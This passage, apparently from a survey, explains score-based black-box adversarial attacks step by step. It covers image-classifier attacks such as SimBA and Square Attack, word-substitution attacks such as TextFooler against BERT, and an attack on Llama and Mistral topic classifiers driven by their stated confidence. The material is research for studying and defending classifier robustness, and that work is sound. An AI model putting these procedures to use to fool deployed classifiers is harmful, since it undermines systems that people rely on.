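The idea is older than ZOO. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) began by overwriting single pixels at random. On CIFAR-10, almost 80% of the pixels they tried changed the label, but only when set to values far outside the valid range for an image. Their second attack returns a valid image. It tries a strong change to each of a random tenth of the pixels and queries the probability of the original class. It then alters the few pixels that lowered this probability most, and in the next round searches small squares around them. On ImageNet it changed about 0.5% of the pixels on average, but on a 224 by 224 image the first round alone would take about 5,000 queries.

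In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) let the attacker change one pixel to any colour. They searched with differential evolution, which improves a population of candidates at once. Each candidate is five numbers (two coordinates and three colour values). Each generation combines random members of the population of 400 into 400 new candidates, and a new candidate replaces its parent if it brings the classifier's scores closer to a wrong label. The attack changed the predicted label of 23% to 35% of images on the original CIFAR-10 test set, depending on the network, and 16% on ImageNet. On a version of CIFAR-10 that includes blurred, rotated and noisy copies, the rates were 64% to 73%. For those higher rates, an image counted as fooled if any of nine targeted attacks succeeded. Each attack could run for 100 generations, so one image could take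 more than 360,000 queries.

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm for targeted attacks. The algorithm starts with a population of noisy copies of the image and ranks them by the logarithm of the target's probability minus the logarithm of all the other classes' combined probability. Higher-ranked copies are more likely to become parents. Each child takes each pixel value from one of two parents, then has random noise added and is clipped to the L-infinity limit. The best copy always passes to the next generation unchanged. On Inception v3, the attack needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO, though ZOO also minimizes the L2 distance.

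### SimBA

Guo and colleagues dropped the population and kept a single image. Their Simple Black-box Attack, SimBA, needs a set $Q$ of orthonormal directions and a step length $\eta$:

1. Set the perturbation $\delta$ to zero and query the original class's probability.
2. Draw a direction $q$ at random from those in $Q$ that the attack has not yet used.
3. Query $x_0 + \delta + \eta q$. If the probability fell, add $\eta q$ to $\delta$ and go to step 5.
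4. Otherwise query $x_0 + \delta - \eta q$. If the probability fell, subtract $\eta q$ from $\delta$. If not, discard the direction.
5. Stop if the label has changed or the budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

If the probability changes linearly along $q$, one of the two signs must lower it. The attack tries one sign first and needs the other only about half the time, so each direction takes about 1.5 queries on average. Guo and colleagues measured 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction.

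The directions are perpendicular, so the length of the perturbation follows from Pythagoras. Let $\alpha_t$ be $\eta$, $-\eta$ or 0, according to what happened to the $t$-th direction. After $T$ directions,

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 = \Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t q_t\Big\|_2^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t^2 \le T\eta^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{T}\,\eta.$$

Halving the step length allows four times as many steps within the same L2 distance. With the step length of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 400 accepted steps give a distance of 4.

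SimBA notes whether the probability went up or down and ignores by how much. This costs surprisingly little. Suppose the gradient $g$ stays fixed and its components along the directions in $Q$ are spread like draws from a normal distribution. The average size of such a draw is 0.80 standard deviations, so a step with the right sign lowers the loss by about $0.80\,\eta\|g\|/\sqrt{d}$. After $T$ accepted steps the perturbation has length $\eta\sqrt{T}$, and its cosine with the direction of steepest descent is about

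$$0.80\sqrt{T/d}.$$

An estimate that weights the same $T$ directions by their measured slopes reaches a cosine of $\sqrt{T/d}$, so ignoring the slopes lowers the cosine by a fifth. By this calculation, SimBA would need about 18% more queries than NES to reach the same cosine, even though it uses fewer queries per direction. Its advantage in practice must come from something the calculation leaves out. The reason may be that SimBA makes every comparison at the current image with the step it will take, whereas NES measures slopes with tiny probes and then takes a much larger step.

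Guo and colleagues tried two sets of directions. In the pixel basis, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. The other basis comes from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. SimBA-DCT starts with the coarsest eighth of these patterns and adds finer ones once those are used up. Either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the original class's probability for 98% of the DCT directions they sampled, compared with 73% of the pixel directions. The DCT directions also lowered it more steeply. The table gives their untargeted results on ResNet-50, with query counts averaged over successes.

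| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 85.4% | 28,174 | 8.27 |
| Bandit method | 80.5% | 5,251 | 5.00 |
| SimBA, pixels | 98.6% | 1,665 | 3.98 |
| SimBA-DCT | 97.8% | 1,283 | 3.06 |

Using coarse patterns cut the median number of queries from 944 to 582, but the attack failed slightly more often because, for some images, no combination of coarse patterns changes the label. ZOO's coarse grid had the same weakness. The DCT basis did not reduce the number of queries in targeted attacks on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

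The success rates in this table favour SimBA because it had no limit on distance. The bandit method's average distance of exactly 5.00 suggests that it had a limit and often reached it. When Andriushchenko and colleagues counted only perturbations of length 5 or less, SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of images on ResNet-50 and the bandit method on 6.8%. One reason they identified for SimBA's failures is that it never returns to a direction, so it cannot undo a step that later turns out to be unhelpful, and every accepted step permanently uses up some of the allowed distance. Its success rate stops rising once the perturbation reaches the limit.

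### SignHunter and the corners of the budget

If the loss were linear, the best perturbation under an L-infinity limit would move each value up or down by the full $\epsilon$, and the attacker would only have to find the signs. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) presents an attack based on this observation, which searches over the signs directly, first on a coarse grid of blocks and then on finer ones.

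Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, proposed a search with no random choices and no settings to tune, called SignHunter. For a vector $s$ of signs, the linear approximation is

$$L(x_0 + \epsilon s) \approx L(x_0) + \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i g_i.$$

Each sign contributes its own term, so the attacker can test a group of signs without knowing the rest:

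1. Start with every sign positive and query $x_0 + \epsilon s$.
2. Flip all the signs and query again. Undo the flip if the loss rose.
3. Flip the first half of the signs, query, and keep or undo the flip. Do the same with the second half.
4. Continue with quarters, eighths and so on, down to single values.
5. Stop as soon as the label changes. If the search finishes first, start again from the image it has reached.

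SignHunter keeps a flip if the gradient entries in the group whose signs were wrong before the flip have a larger total magnitude than those whose signs were right. The search is very fast when the starting signs are right in one half of the image and wrong in the other. If all gradient entries are also equally large, SignHunter needs three queries, whereas flipping signs one by one would need more queries than there are pixel values.

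A complete SignHunter search takes about $2d$ queries, which is 536,406 for Inception v3. If the linear approximation holds, the result is at least as good as one step of length $\epsilon$ along the signs of the exact gradient. Even if an interface reported how many signs were wrong, finding all the correct signs would still take at least $d/\log_2(d+1)$ queries, or about 14,900. With a budget of 10,000 queries, SignHunter completes the round in which each group holds about 65 values but never reaches single values. An attack can succeed without all the correct signs. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly gave an attacker the correct signs for only the largest 30% of gradient entries and random signs for the rest, about 70% of images changed label.

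In tests on three datasets, SignHunter needed fewer queries than NES, the bandit method and a third gradient estimator to reach any given success rate. The exception was ImageNet with an L2 limit, where the bandit method did better once the success rate passed about 35%. SignHunter always changes every pixel value by the same amount, and an L2 limit of 5 spread over Inception v3's inputs allows a change of only 0.01 to each. A gradient method can stay within the same limit while making larger changes to the pixel values that matter most.

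### Square Attack

Square Attack combines SimBA's single image and simple comparison with SignHunter's full-sized changes. The general method, random search, dates from 1963: add a random change to the current point and keep it if the objective improves. Andriushchenko and colleagues' contribution was the distribution from which to draw the changes. The L-infinity version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, choose $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random and add it to the original values. Clip the result to the valid range.
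2. Query the striped image and record its margin.
3. Look up the current side length $h$ in the schedule, and choose a random position for an $h$ by $h$ square.
4. For each colour channel, draw $\rho$ as $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ with equal probability, and add it to every value of that channel inside the square.
5. Clip every value to within $\epsilon$ of the original image and to the valid range.
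6. Query the new image. If its margin is strictly lower than the best so far, keep it. Otherwise go back to the previous image.
7. Stop if the margin is below zero or the budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 3.

The $2\epsilon$ in step 4 keeps the search at the edge of the budget. If a value was 0.40 in the original image and $\epsilon$ = 0.05, the stripes change it to either 0.35 or 0.45. Adding 0.10 then gives 0.45 or 0.55, and clipping reduces 0.55 to 0.45. The square therefore ends up as the original image with each colour channel shifted by the full $\epsilon$ in one direction, except that values close to black or white move less.

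The schedule depends on one setting, the fraction $p$ of the image that a square covers at the start. The side length is $\sqrt{p}$ times the width of the image, rounded to a whole number. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves $p$ at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Andriushchenko and colleagues used $p$ = 0.05 on ImageNet. For a 224 by 224 image, this gives a side of 50 pixels at first, 35 after the tenth iteration, 25 after the fiftieth, 18 after the two-hundredth and 3 after the last halving. The attack finds the broad pattern with early squares and adjusts details with later ones, much as SignHunter moves from halves to smaller groups. Unlike SignHunter's groups, the squares can lie anywhere and overlap, so a later square can undo part of an earlier one.

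An L2 limit applies to the perturbation as a whole, so it requires a different proposal. The L2 version picks two windows, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the distance this frees to put a stronger pattern in the other.

### Four proposals

The scores in this example are invented. An attacker runs Square Attack on the cat photograph from the first section. The photograph is 224 pixels wide, so the first squares measure 50 by 50 pixels.

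| Query | Cat | Lynx | Fox | Dog | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.21 | starting point |
| Square 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 | accepted |
| Square 2 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.15 | rejected |
| Square 3 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 | accepted |
| Square 4 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.07 | −0.04 | label is now "lynx" |

The stripes reduce the margin from 0.37 to 0.21. Square 1 lands on, say, the cat's face and replaces the stripes there with a uniform shift that raises red and blue and lowers green. This reduces the margin further, so the attack keeps the change.

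Square 2 lowers the probability of "cat" further, but it lowers "lynx" by more, so the margin rises to 0.15 and the attack undoes the change. Square 3 raises "cat" by one percentage point and "lynx" by two, so the margin drops from 0.10 to 0.09 and the attack keeps the change. SimBA's rule depends only on the probability of "cat", so it would have accepted square 2 and rejected square 3. Square 4 takes the margin below zero, and the attack stops after five queries.

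Square Attack needs far less information than the confidence scores provide. It uses each query's result only to check whether the margin has fallen below its previous best and whether the label has changed. It ignores the size of the change in margin, and a rejected proposal has no influence on the next one.

### Why squares?

Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the square shape using the first layer of a convolutional network, which slides small filters, for example 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A perturbation can change that sum most when it covers the whole filter, so an attacker who may alter $k$ pixels should arrange them to cover as many complete filter positions as possible. An $a$ by $b$ rectangle covers $(a-s+1)(b-s+1)$ positions of an $s$ by $s$ filter. With 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square covers 16 positions, a 4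 by 9 rectangle covers 14, and a 3 by 12 rectangle covers 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the square, or the shape nearest to it, always covers the most positions.

This argument concerns only how large the change in one layer could be, and the filter's weights might cancel that change. A second argument, about the signs of the shifts, relies on the same regularity as the bandit method's tiles, which is that nearby pixels tend to have similar gradients. If the gradient has the same sign and size throughout a square of side $h$ pixels, the effects of shifting every pixel equally add up to a total proportional to $h^2$. If each pixel's shift has an independent random sign, most of the effects cancel and the total is typically proportional to $h$. For a square of side 50, the uniform shift is therefore about 50 times as effective.

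Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran ablations, replacing one component of the attack at a time to measure how much each choice matters. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50 with $\epsilon$ = 0.05. Every variant succeeded on every image, so only the query counts differ.

| Shape of the change | Random signs | Start | Mean queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | one per value | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
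| Scattered pixels | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | one per value | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one in total | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

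Most of the reduction in queries comes from putting the changed pixels next to each other. Replacing scattered pixels with rectangles cuts the mean from 339 queries to 93, and replacing rectangles with squares only cuts it to 73. That last reduction may not be due to shape alone, because the rectangles also varied randomly in area. The results therefore support the idea that a change should fill whole filters, but they give weaker support to the claim that squares are best. Random variation is too small to explain the differences, because the mean stayed within a few queries of 72 over ten repetitions of the full attack. The choice of $p$ matters little, since every value from 0.0125 to 0.4 kept the mean below 140.

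Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that random search eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. Their proof covers the variant that chooses a sign for each value separately, which needs twice as many queries as the final attack. It cannot cover the final attack, because a fine checkerboard pattern is perpendicular to every uniform square with an even side. If the gradient had this pattern, adding such a square would make no progress. The attack depends on the gradients of image classifiers not having this pattern, and evidently they do not.

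### Query counts against the bandit method and SimBA

The main comparison ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with up to 10,000 queries per photograph and perturbation limits of 0.05 for L-infinity and 5 for L2. Each cell lists the figures for Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG16, in that order. Query counts include only successful attacks.

| Limit | Attack | Failures | Mean queries | Median queries |
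|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Bandit method | 3.4%, 1.4%, 2.0% | 957, 727, 394 | 218, 136, 36 |
| L-infinity | SignHunter | 1.0%, 0.1%, 0.3% | 471, 129, 95 | 95, 39, 43 |
| L-infinity | Square Attack | 0.3%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 197, 73, 31 | 24, 11, 1 |
| L2 | Bandit method | 9.8%, 6.8%, 10.2% | 1,486, 939, 511 | 660, 392, 196 |
| L2 | SimBA-DCT | 35.5%, 12.7%, 7.9% | 651, 582, 452 | 564, 467, 360 |
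| L2 | Square Attack | 7.1%, 0.7%, 0.8% | 1,100, 616, 377 | 385, 170, 109 |

The median of 1 on VGG16 means that the random stripes changed the label of at least half the images before the attack tried any squares.

The bandit method does better in this comparison than in its own paper. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that its code chose the correctly classified images without first rescaling the pixel values as the networks expected. After they fixed this, its L2 failure rate on VGG16 fell from 17.2% to 10.2%. The bug therefore at least partly explains the poor result that Ilyas and colleagues had reported on that network. The comparison did not include NES, so it is unknown whether the fix would also help that method.

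Square Attack's lead over the bandit method is much larger under the L-infinity limit than under the L2 limit. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the bandit method averages about 1,260 queries per image on Inception v3 under the L-infinity limit, and Square Attack averages about 230. Under the L2 limit, the averages are about 2,320 and 1,730, so Square Attack uses about a quarter fewer queries. In targeted L2 attacks on the same network, Square Attack failed more often than the bandit method.

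Attacks are also harder under a tighter limit. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05, at which changes are visible, Square Attack needed a mean of 73 queries on ResNet-50. With a limit of four brightness levels out of 255, at which changes are not visible, the mean rose to 652, and the attack failed on 5.4% of images on Inception v3.

### When a gradient estimate is still better

In their survey, Suya and colleagues conclude that attacks that don't estimate gradients tend to do better under a fixed perturbation budget, especially an L-infinity one, and that gradient estimation does better when the attacker wants the smallest possible perturbation.

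As with NES, an L-infinity budget leaves room for movement that does not lower the loss, but an attacker who wants the smallest L2 perturbation has no such room. If the loss is roughly linear, a perturbation with cosine $c$ to the gradient has to be $1/c$ times as long as the shortest one that changes the label. To come within a factor of two of the shortest, the attacker needs a cosine of one half. Without priors, that takes measurements along a quarter of all dimensions, or about 37,600 directions for a 224 by 224 image, which is more information than a few hundred squares can supply.

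Square Attack also doesn't minimize the size of its perturbation, whereas ZOO includes the distance from the original input in its objective. Every Square Attack proposal lies at the edge of the perturbation limit, and the acceptance rule depends only on the margin. An attacker could rerun the attack with smaller and smaller limits, but each run would be harder than the last.

Regardless of the query budget, random search has the further advantage of not needing a gradient to exist. It therefore works on models with steps and jumps in their output, where a finite difference over a tiny distance may be zero or meaningless. For this reason, researchers have since used Square Attack to test defences.

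### Changing only a few pixels

Under an L0 limit, the search has to choose both the pixels and their colours, and the gradient for a tiny change is a poor guide to the effect of turning a pixel pure red. The early few-pixel attacks worked mostly on small images. *Back in Black* describes one, tested on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, that ranks single-pixel changes by their effect on the scores. *Sparse-RS* (2020) applied random search to the problem, with new proposal distributions for scattered pixels, patches and frames. With scattered pixels, it succeeded more often than the best white-box attacks of the time.

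Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024), in *BruSLeAttack*, simplified the search by settling the colours in advance. The attacker generates one random image $x'$ in which every colour value is 0 or 1, and then looks only for a mask $u$ that marks which pixels to copy from it:

$$x = u\,x' + (1 - u)\,x_0, \qquad \text{with at most } B \text{ pixels marked.}$$

The attack begins with several random masks of $B$ pixels and keeps the one with the lowest loss. In each round it swaps some of the pixels in the mask for new ones, queries the classifier on the result, and keeps the new mask if the loss fell. It swaps many pixels at first and fewer later, just as Square Attack shrinks its squares over time.

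Unlike Square Attack, it also remembers its failures. For each pixel $i$ it counts the rounds $n_i$ in which the pixel was in the mask and the times $a_i$ that removing it made the loss worse. These give the pixel a weight,

$$w_i = w_0 + \frac{a_i + 0.01}{n_i + 0.01} - 1,$$

where $w_0$ is the starting weight. The fraction stays near zero for a pixel that the attack can remove without harm, and is larger for one whose removal keeps hurting. When the attack decides which marked pixels to retain, it draws them in proportion to these weights. For new pixels, it favours places where the random image differs most from the original.

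Vo and colleagues report that BruSLeAttack has higher success rates than *Sparse-RS* within 10,000 queries. In one targeted attack, changing 80 of about 50,000 pixels made ResNet-50 label a minibus as a warplane, while a vision transformer, which is not built from convolutional filters, took 220. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a defence paper, still treats BruSLeAttack as the strongest few-pixel attack that uses scores. *STROKE* (2026) uses contiguous shapes in a few-pixel attack too, building its perturbations from thin rectangles drawn at any angle.

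## Text classifiers: using scores to choose which words to change, 2018 to 2026

An image attack can shift a pixel value by a twentieth of its range, but an attacker changing a sentence must either replace a word, such as "film" with "movie", or leave it alone. A reader can see any replacement. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, add that the classifier's loss has no gradient with respect to a word. The loss does have a gradient with respect to the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, but a small step from one embedding rarely reaches another word's embedding.

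Attacks on text swap whole words or misspell them in ways that a reader will correct. Rules about which swaps are acceptable replace the perturbation budget. The class scores still guide the search, because a single swap usually changes them even when the label stays the same. The search needs this guidance because a text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes for each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions, or about $10^{73}$ for a 43-word news item with 50 substitutes per word.

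### TextFooler

Most score-guided attacks on text rank the words by their effect on the score and then try substitutes in that order. The best-known example is TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). The notation $F_k(X)$ means the probability of class $k$ on text $X$, and $y$ is the original class.

1. Query the original text and record $F_y(X)$.
2. Delete each word $w_i$ in turn, query the shortened text $X_{\setminus i}$, and compute the word's importance, $I_i = F_y(X) - F_y(X_{\setminus i})$. If the deletion changes the label to another class $k$, add that class's gain, $F_k(X_{\setminus i}) - F_k(X)$.
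3. Sort the words by importance and drop stop words such as "the" and "when".
4. Take the next word and find its 50 nearest neighbours among embeddings that pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Keep those that are similar enough and have the same part of speech.
5. Put each candidate into the text. Discard it if a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, rates the new text as too different. Query the target on the rest.
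6. If any candidate changes the label, choose the one whose text is most similar to the original, and stop.
7. Otherwise keep the candidate that gives the original class the lowest probability, provided it improves on the current text, and return to step 4. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

Step 7 follows SimBA's rule and ignores the margin.

In an invented example, a classifier gives the headline "Chip maker's shares slump after profit warning" a probability of 0.81 for business and 0.14 for technology. Deleting "shares" lowers business to 0.58, deleting "profit" lowers it to 0.63, and deleting "chip" raises it to 0.88, so the attack starts with "shares". Replacing that word with "stakes" gives business 0.66 and replacing it with "portions" gives 0.49, so the attack keeps "portions". It then replaces "profit" with "gain", and business falls to 0.38 while technology rises to 0.52.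 The headline now reads "Chip maker's portions slump after gain warning", and its label has changed after eleven queries, eight of them used to rank the words.

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on BERT, a pre-trained language model they had trained further for each task. The AG News dataset contains news items labeled with one of four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). The other three datasets contain positive and negative reviews. MR has single sentences about films, IMDB has full film reviews, and Yelp has reviews of businesses.

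| Dataset | Classes | Mean words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| MR | 2 | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 2 | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 2 | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |

These figures give a success rate of about 87% on both AG News and MR, so having four classes did not protect the topic classifier. However, the attack had to change the largest share of words on AG News, and the altered texts were the least similar to their originals. This may be because many words in a news item indicate its topic, while a few adjectives can decide whether a review is positive or negative. The datasets also differ in length and style, so the table can't isolate the effect of the number of classes. Two older kinds of network did worse than BERT on AG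 News, with accuracy falling to 1.5% and 3.8%.

To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random. BERT's accuracy under this attack was 80.8% on AG News and 68.3% on MR.

### A genetic alternative

Alzantot and colleagues had attacked text a year earlier with a genetic algorithm much like GenAttack, their attack on images. It needs no ranking:

1. Make 60 copies of the text and change one word in each. To do so, pick a word at random, favouring words with many near neighbours. Take up to eight neighbours, keep the four that a language model finds most plausible in context, query the target with each, and use the one that most raises the probability of the target class.
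2. Find the copy with the highest target probability. Stop if it has the target label.
3. Carry that copy over unchanged and breed 59 children much as GenAttack does, taking each word from one of two parents.
4. Change one more word in each child as in step 1, and return to step 2. Give up after 20 generations.

Each generation takes up to about 240 queries. On IMDB reviews cut to 100 words, the attack changed the predicted label of 97% of the reviews that the classifier had classified correctly, replacing 14.7% of the words on average. The population helped, since repeating the one-word change on a single copy succeeded on only 52%.

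### Comparing searches under the same rules

Jin and colleagues reported 99.7% success on IMDB for TextFooler with only 5.1% of words changed. Its apparent advantage over the genetic attack could come from its search method or from its different constraints on acceptable substitutes. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) separated the two factors using *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework that lets researchers combine any search with any set of constraints. On MR, with TextFooler's constraints applied to both, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's search (95.0% of texts against 91.1%), but it used 3,226 queries per text against 77.

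Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared more search methods in *Searching for a Search Method*. Besides ranked and genetic search, they tested particle swarm optimisation, which also evolves a population, and greedy search, which tries every substitute for every remaining word before each change. They also tested beam search, which works like greedy search but keeps the best eight texts instead of one. The table gives their results for BERT on Yelp with two sources of substitutes. The strict source accepts only very close neighbours in the embedding space, while HowNet, a hand-built database of word meanings, offers many more substitutes. Query counts cover successful attacks only.

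| Search | Strict: success | Queries | HowNet: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9% | 61 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

The source of substitute words affected the success rate far more than the search method did. Switching from the strict source to HowNet raised ranked search's success rate from 33.7% to 91.9%. Under the strict rules, the best search method beat the worst by 17 points.

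Random order does much better here than in the test by Jin and colleagues, because Yoo and colleagues let the search continue through the whole text instead of stopping at a fixed share of words. Ranking evidently matters most when the attacker is allowed to change only a few words.

Yoo and colleagues also compared the searches at equal query budgets, up to 20,000 queries per text on Yelp and 3,000 on MR. Ranked search did best at small budgets because it visits each word once, so the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. Greedy and beam search re-evaluate the remaining words after every change, so their queries grow with the square of the length, but they did better than ranked search at larger budgets. Genetic search did worse. Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and substitutes, none of which involved topic classification, it used more queries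 than beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in one.

Search methods need to be compared under the same rules. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes a genetic attack guided by the margin, the gap between the two class scores. In its best case, the attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, compared with 27.6% for BAE, which takes its substitutes from BERT. However, the genetic attack changed nearly twice as many words and, unlike BAE, set no minimum for similarity of meaning. The result therefore doesn't establish that the genetic search itself is better.

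### Do the substitutions keep the meaning?

TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" in a description of a film, and the classifier changed its label from positive to negative. This counts as a successful attack, although a human reader might well agree with the new label.

The human studies in the original papers were reassuring. Alzantot and colleagues, who introduced the genetic attack, found that 92.3% of responses gave the altered reviews their original label. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues found 92% agreement on labels for MR and a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues argue that asking about similarity is misleading, since two texts that differ by a few words look similar even if they mean different things. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1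 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals.

Evidence from topic classification supports the same conclusion. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 word swaps made on AG News by PWWS, a ranked attack that takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. Only 20% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the sentence. Another 75% were synonyms for a different sense of the word, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in a favourable review. This is a strict test, because a word can preserve the meaning well enough without being a listed synonym.

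Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, asked people to judge individual swaps from four attacks on AG News and Yelp. Raters at least somewhat agreed that the meaning survived in 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 13% of those by PWWS. If $q$ is this share and $p(i)$ is the probability that an attack changes $i$ words, the share of attacks in which every swap is acceptable is about

$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i.$$

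With $q$ at 0.24, an attack that changes three words has a 1.4% chance of passing. Hauser and colleagues estimate that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks fail this test. The formula wrongly assumes that swaps are independent, but Hauser and colleagues think the estimate is, if anything, generous.

These findings are consistent with the high agreement on labels, since a clumsy rewrite of a football report may garble its details and still obviously be about sport. Such a text may be good enough for an attacker who only needs the classifier to misfile the report, but a rewrite meant to show that a classifier reacts to differences that don't matter has to keep the original meaning. The studies of label agreement covered sentiment and logical entailment, so they don't show how often people would still assign altered AG News items to their original topic.

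### What remains under stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. Ratings for preserving meaning rose to about 4, but the success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp and from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR. The word threshold caused most of the drop. Without it, the success rate on Yelp was 74.6%.

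Hauser and colleagues also found a flaw in TextFooler's sentence check. The check compares each new text with the previous version instead of the original, so a series of small changes can add up to a difference well past the limit. The table shows TextFooler's success rate against BERT after they corrected the check and then raised the thresholds.

| Version of TextFooler | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | AG News | Yelp |
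|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.5 | 0.88, from previous version | 85% | 90% |
| Corrected | 0.5 | 0.88, from original | 25% | 49% |
| Corrected | 0.7 | 0.90, from original | 12% | 25% |
| Corrected | 0.8 | 0.90, from original | 8% | 11% |

On the topic task, correcting the comparison removed about 70% of the successes before any threshold changed. The low figures still understate what a determined attacker could achieve, because they come from ranked search, which takes less computation than more thorough searches. Yoo and colleagues also required a word similarity of 0.90, though with a different sentence check, and particle swarm search still succeeded on 47% of Yelp reviews under these strict rules.

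Training can also reduce the success rate. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of the texts with randomly substituted words, which cut the published TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 52% on AG News without lowering ordinary accuracy. Averaging the logits over eight randomly reworded copies of each input lowered it to about 4%. But they did not let the attack query the averaged system, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

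### Classifiers built from large language models

A developer can now build a topic classifier by prompting a chatbot to name a text's topic. Such a system often returns only words, so an attacker may have no class scores to guide the search. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, built substitute scores from the model's stated confidence. They prompted the model for 20 guesses at the label, then had it rate its confidence in each guess on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". They added up points for each class, giving more to confident guesses, and divided by the total to get a rough score vector.

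Their attack picks up to five words at random, tries synonyms for each, and keeps a swap if the original class's score falls. They compared it with two label-only attacks, SSPAttack and TextHoaxer, which change the text heavily to force a wrong label, then undo as many changes as they can. The targets were Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two small open models. SST-2 is a two-class set of film review sentences.

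| Model and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success, stated confidence | Success, SSPAttack | Success, TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AG News | 61.6% | 43.1% | 30.7% | 26.7% | 19.4% |
| Mistral, AG News | 66.0% | 40.8% | 38.3% | 20.0% | 26.4% |
| Llama, SST-2 | 90.6% | 72.7% | 19.7% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 87.9% | 71.8% | 17.9% | 14.1% | 16.1% |

Stated confidence helped in all four cases, though only slightly for Mistral on SST-2. On AG News, the new attack's successful attempts on Llama took an average of 42 queries, compared with 153 for SSPAttack. When failed attempts are included, both attacks averaged about 43 queries, and on SST-2 the new attack needed about twice as many as SSPAttack.

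The success rates are far below TextFooler's against BERT, but the five-word limit and a similarity threshold make this a harder test. The models were also much less accurate on AG News before the attack because they had no training on the task, which may have left many items close to a wrong label. Formento and colleagues did not run the same search with the models' actual probabilities, so the results don't show how much guidance an attacker loses by relying on stated confidence.

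## Adding a surrogate model: gray-box search, 2019 to 2026

In the searches described so far, the attacker learns about the target only by querying it. An attacker who also has a surrogate model can compute the surrogate's exact gradients without querying the target. Those gradients are partly wrong for the target, but the attacker can use the target's scores to correct them. Suya and colleagues call attacks that combine a surrogate with queries "hybrid". Many of these are gray-box attacks under NIST's definitions.

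### Why adversarial examples transfer

A small step against the surrogate's gradient lowers the target's margin whenever the two models' gradients have a positive cosine similarity. Even a tiny positive value is enough, as the gradient estimates from random directions showed.

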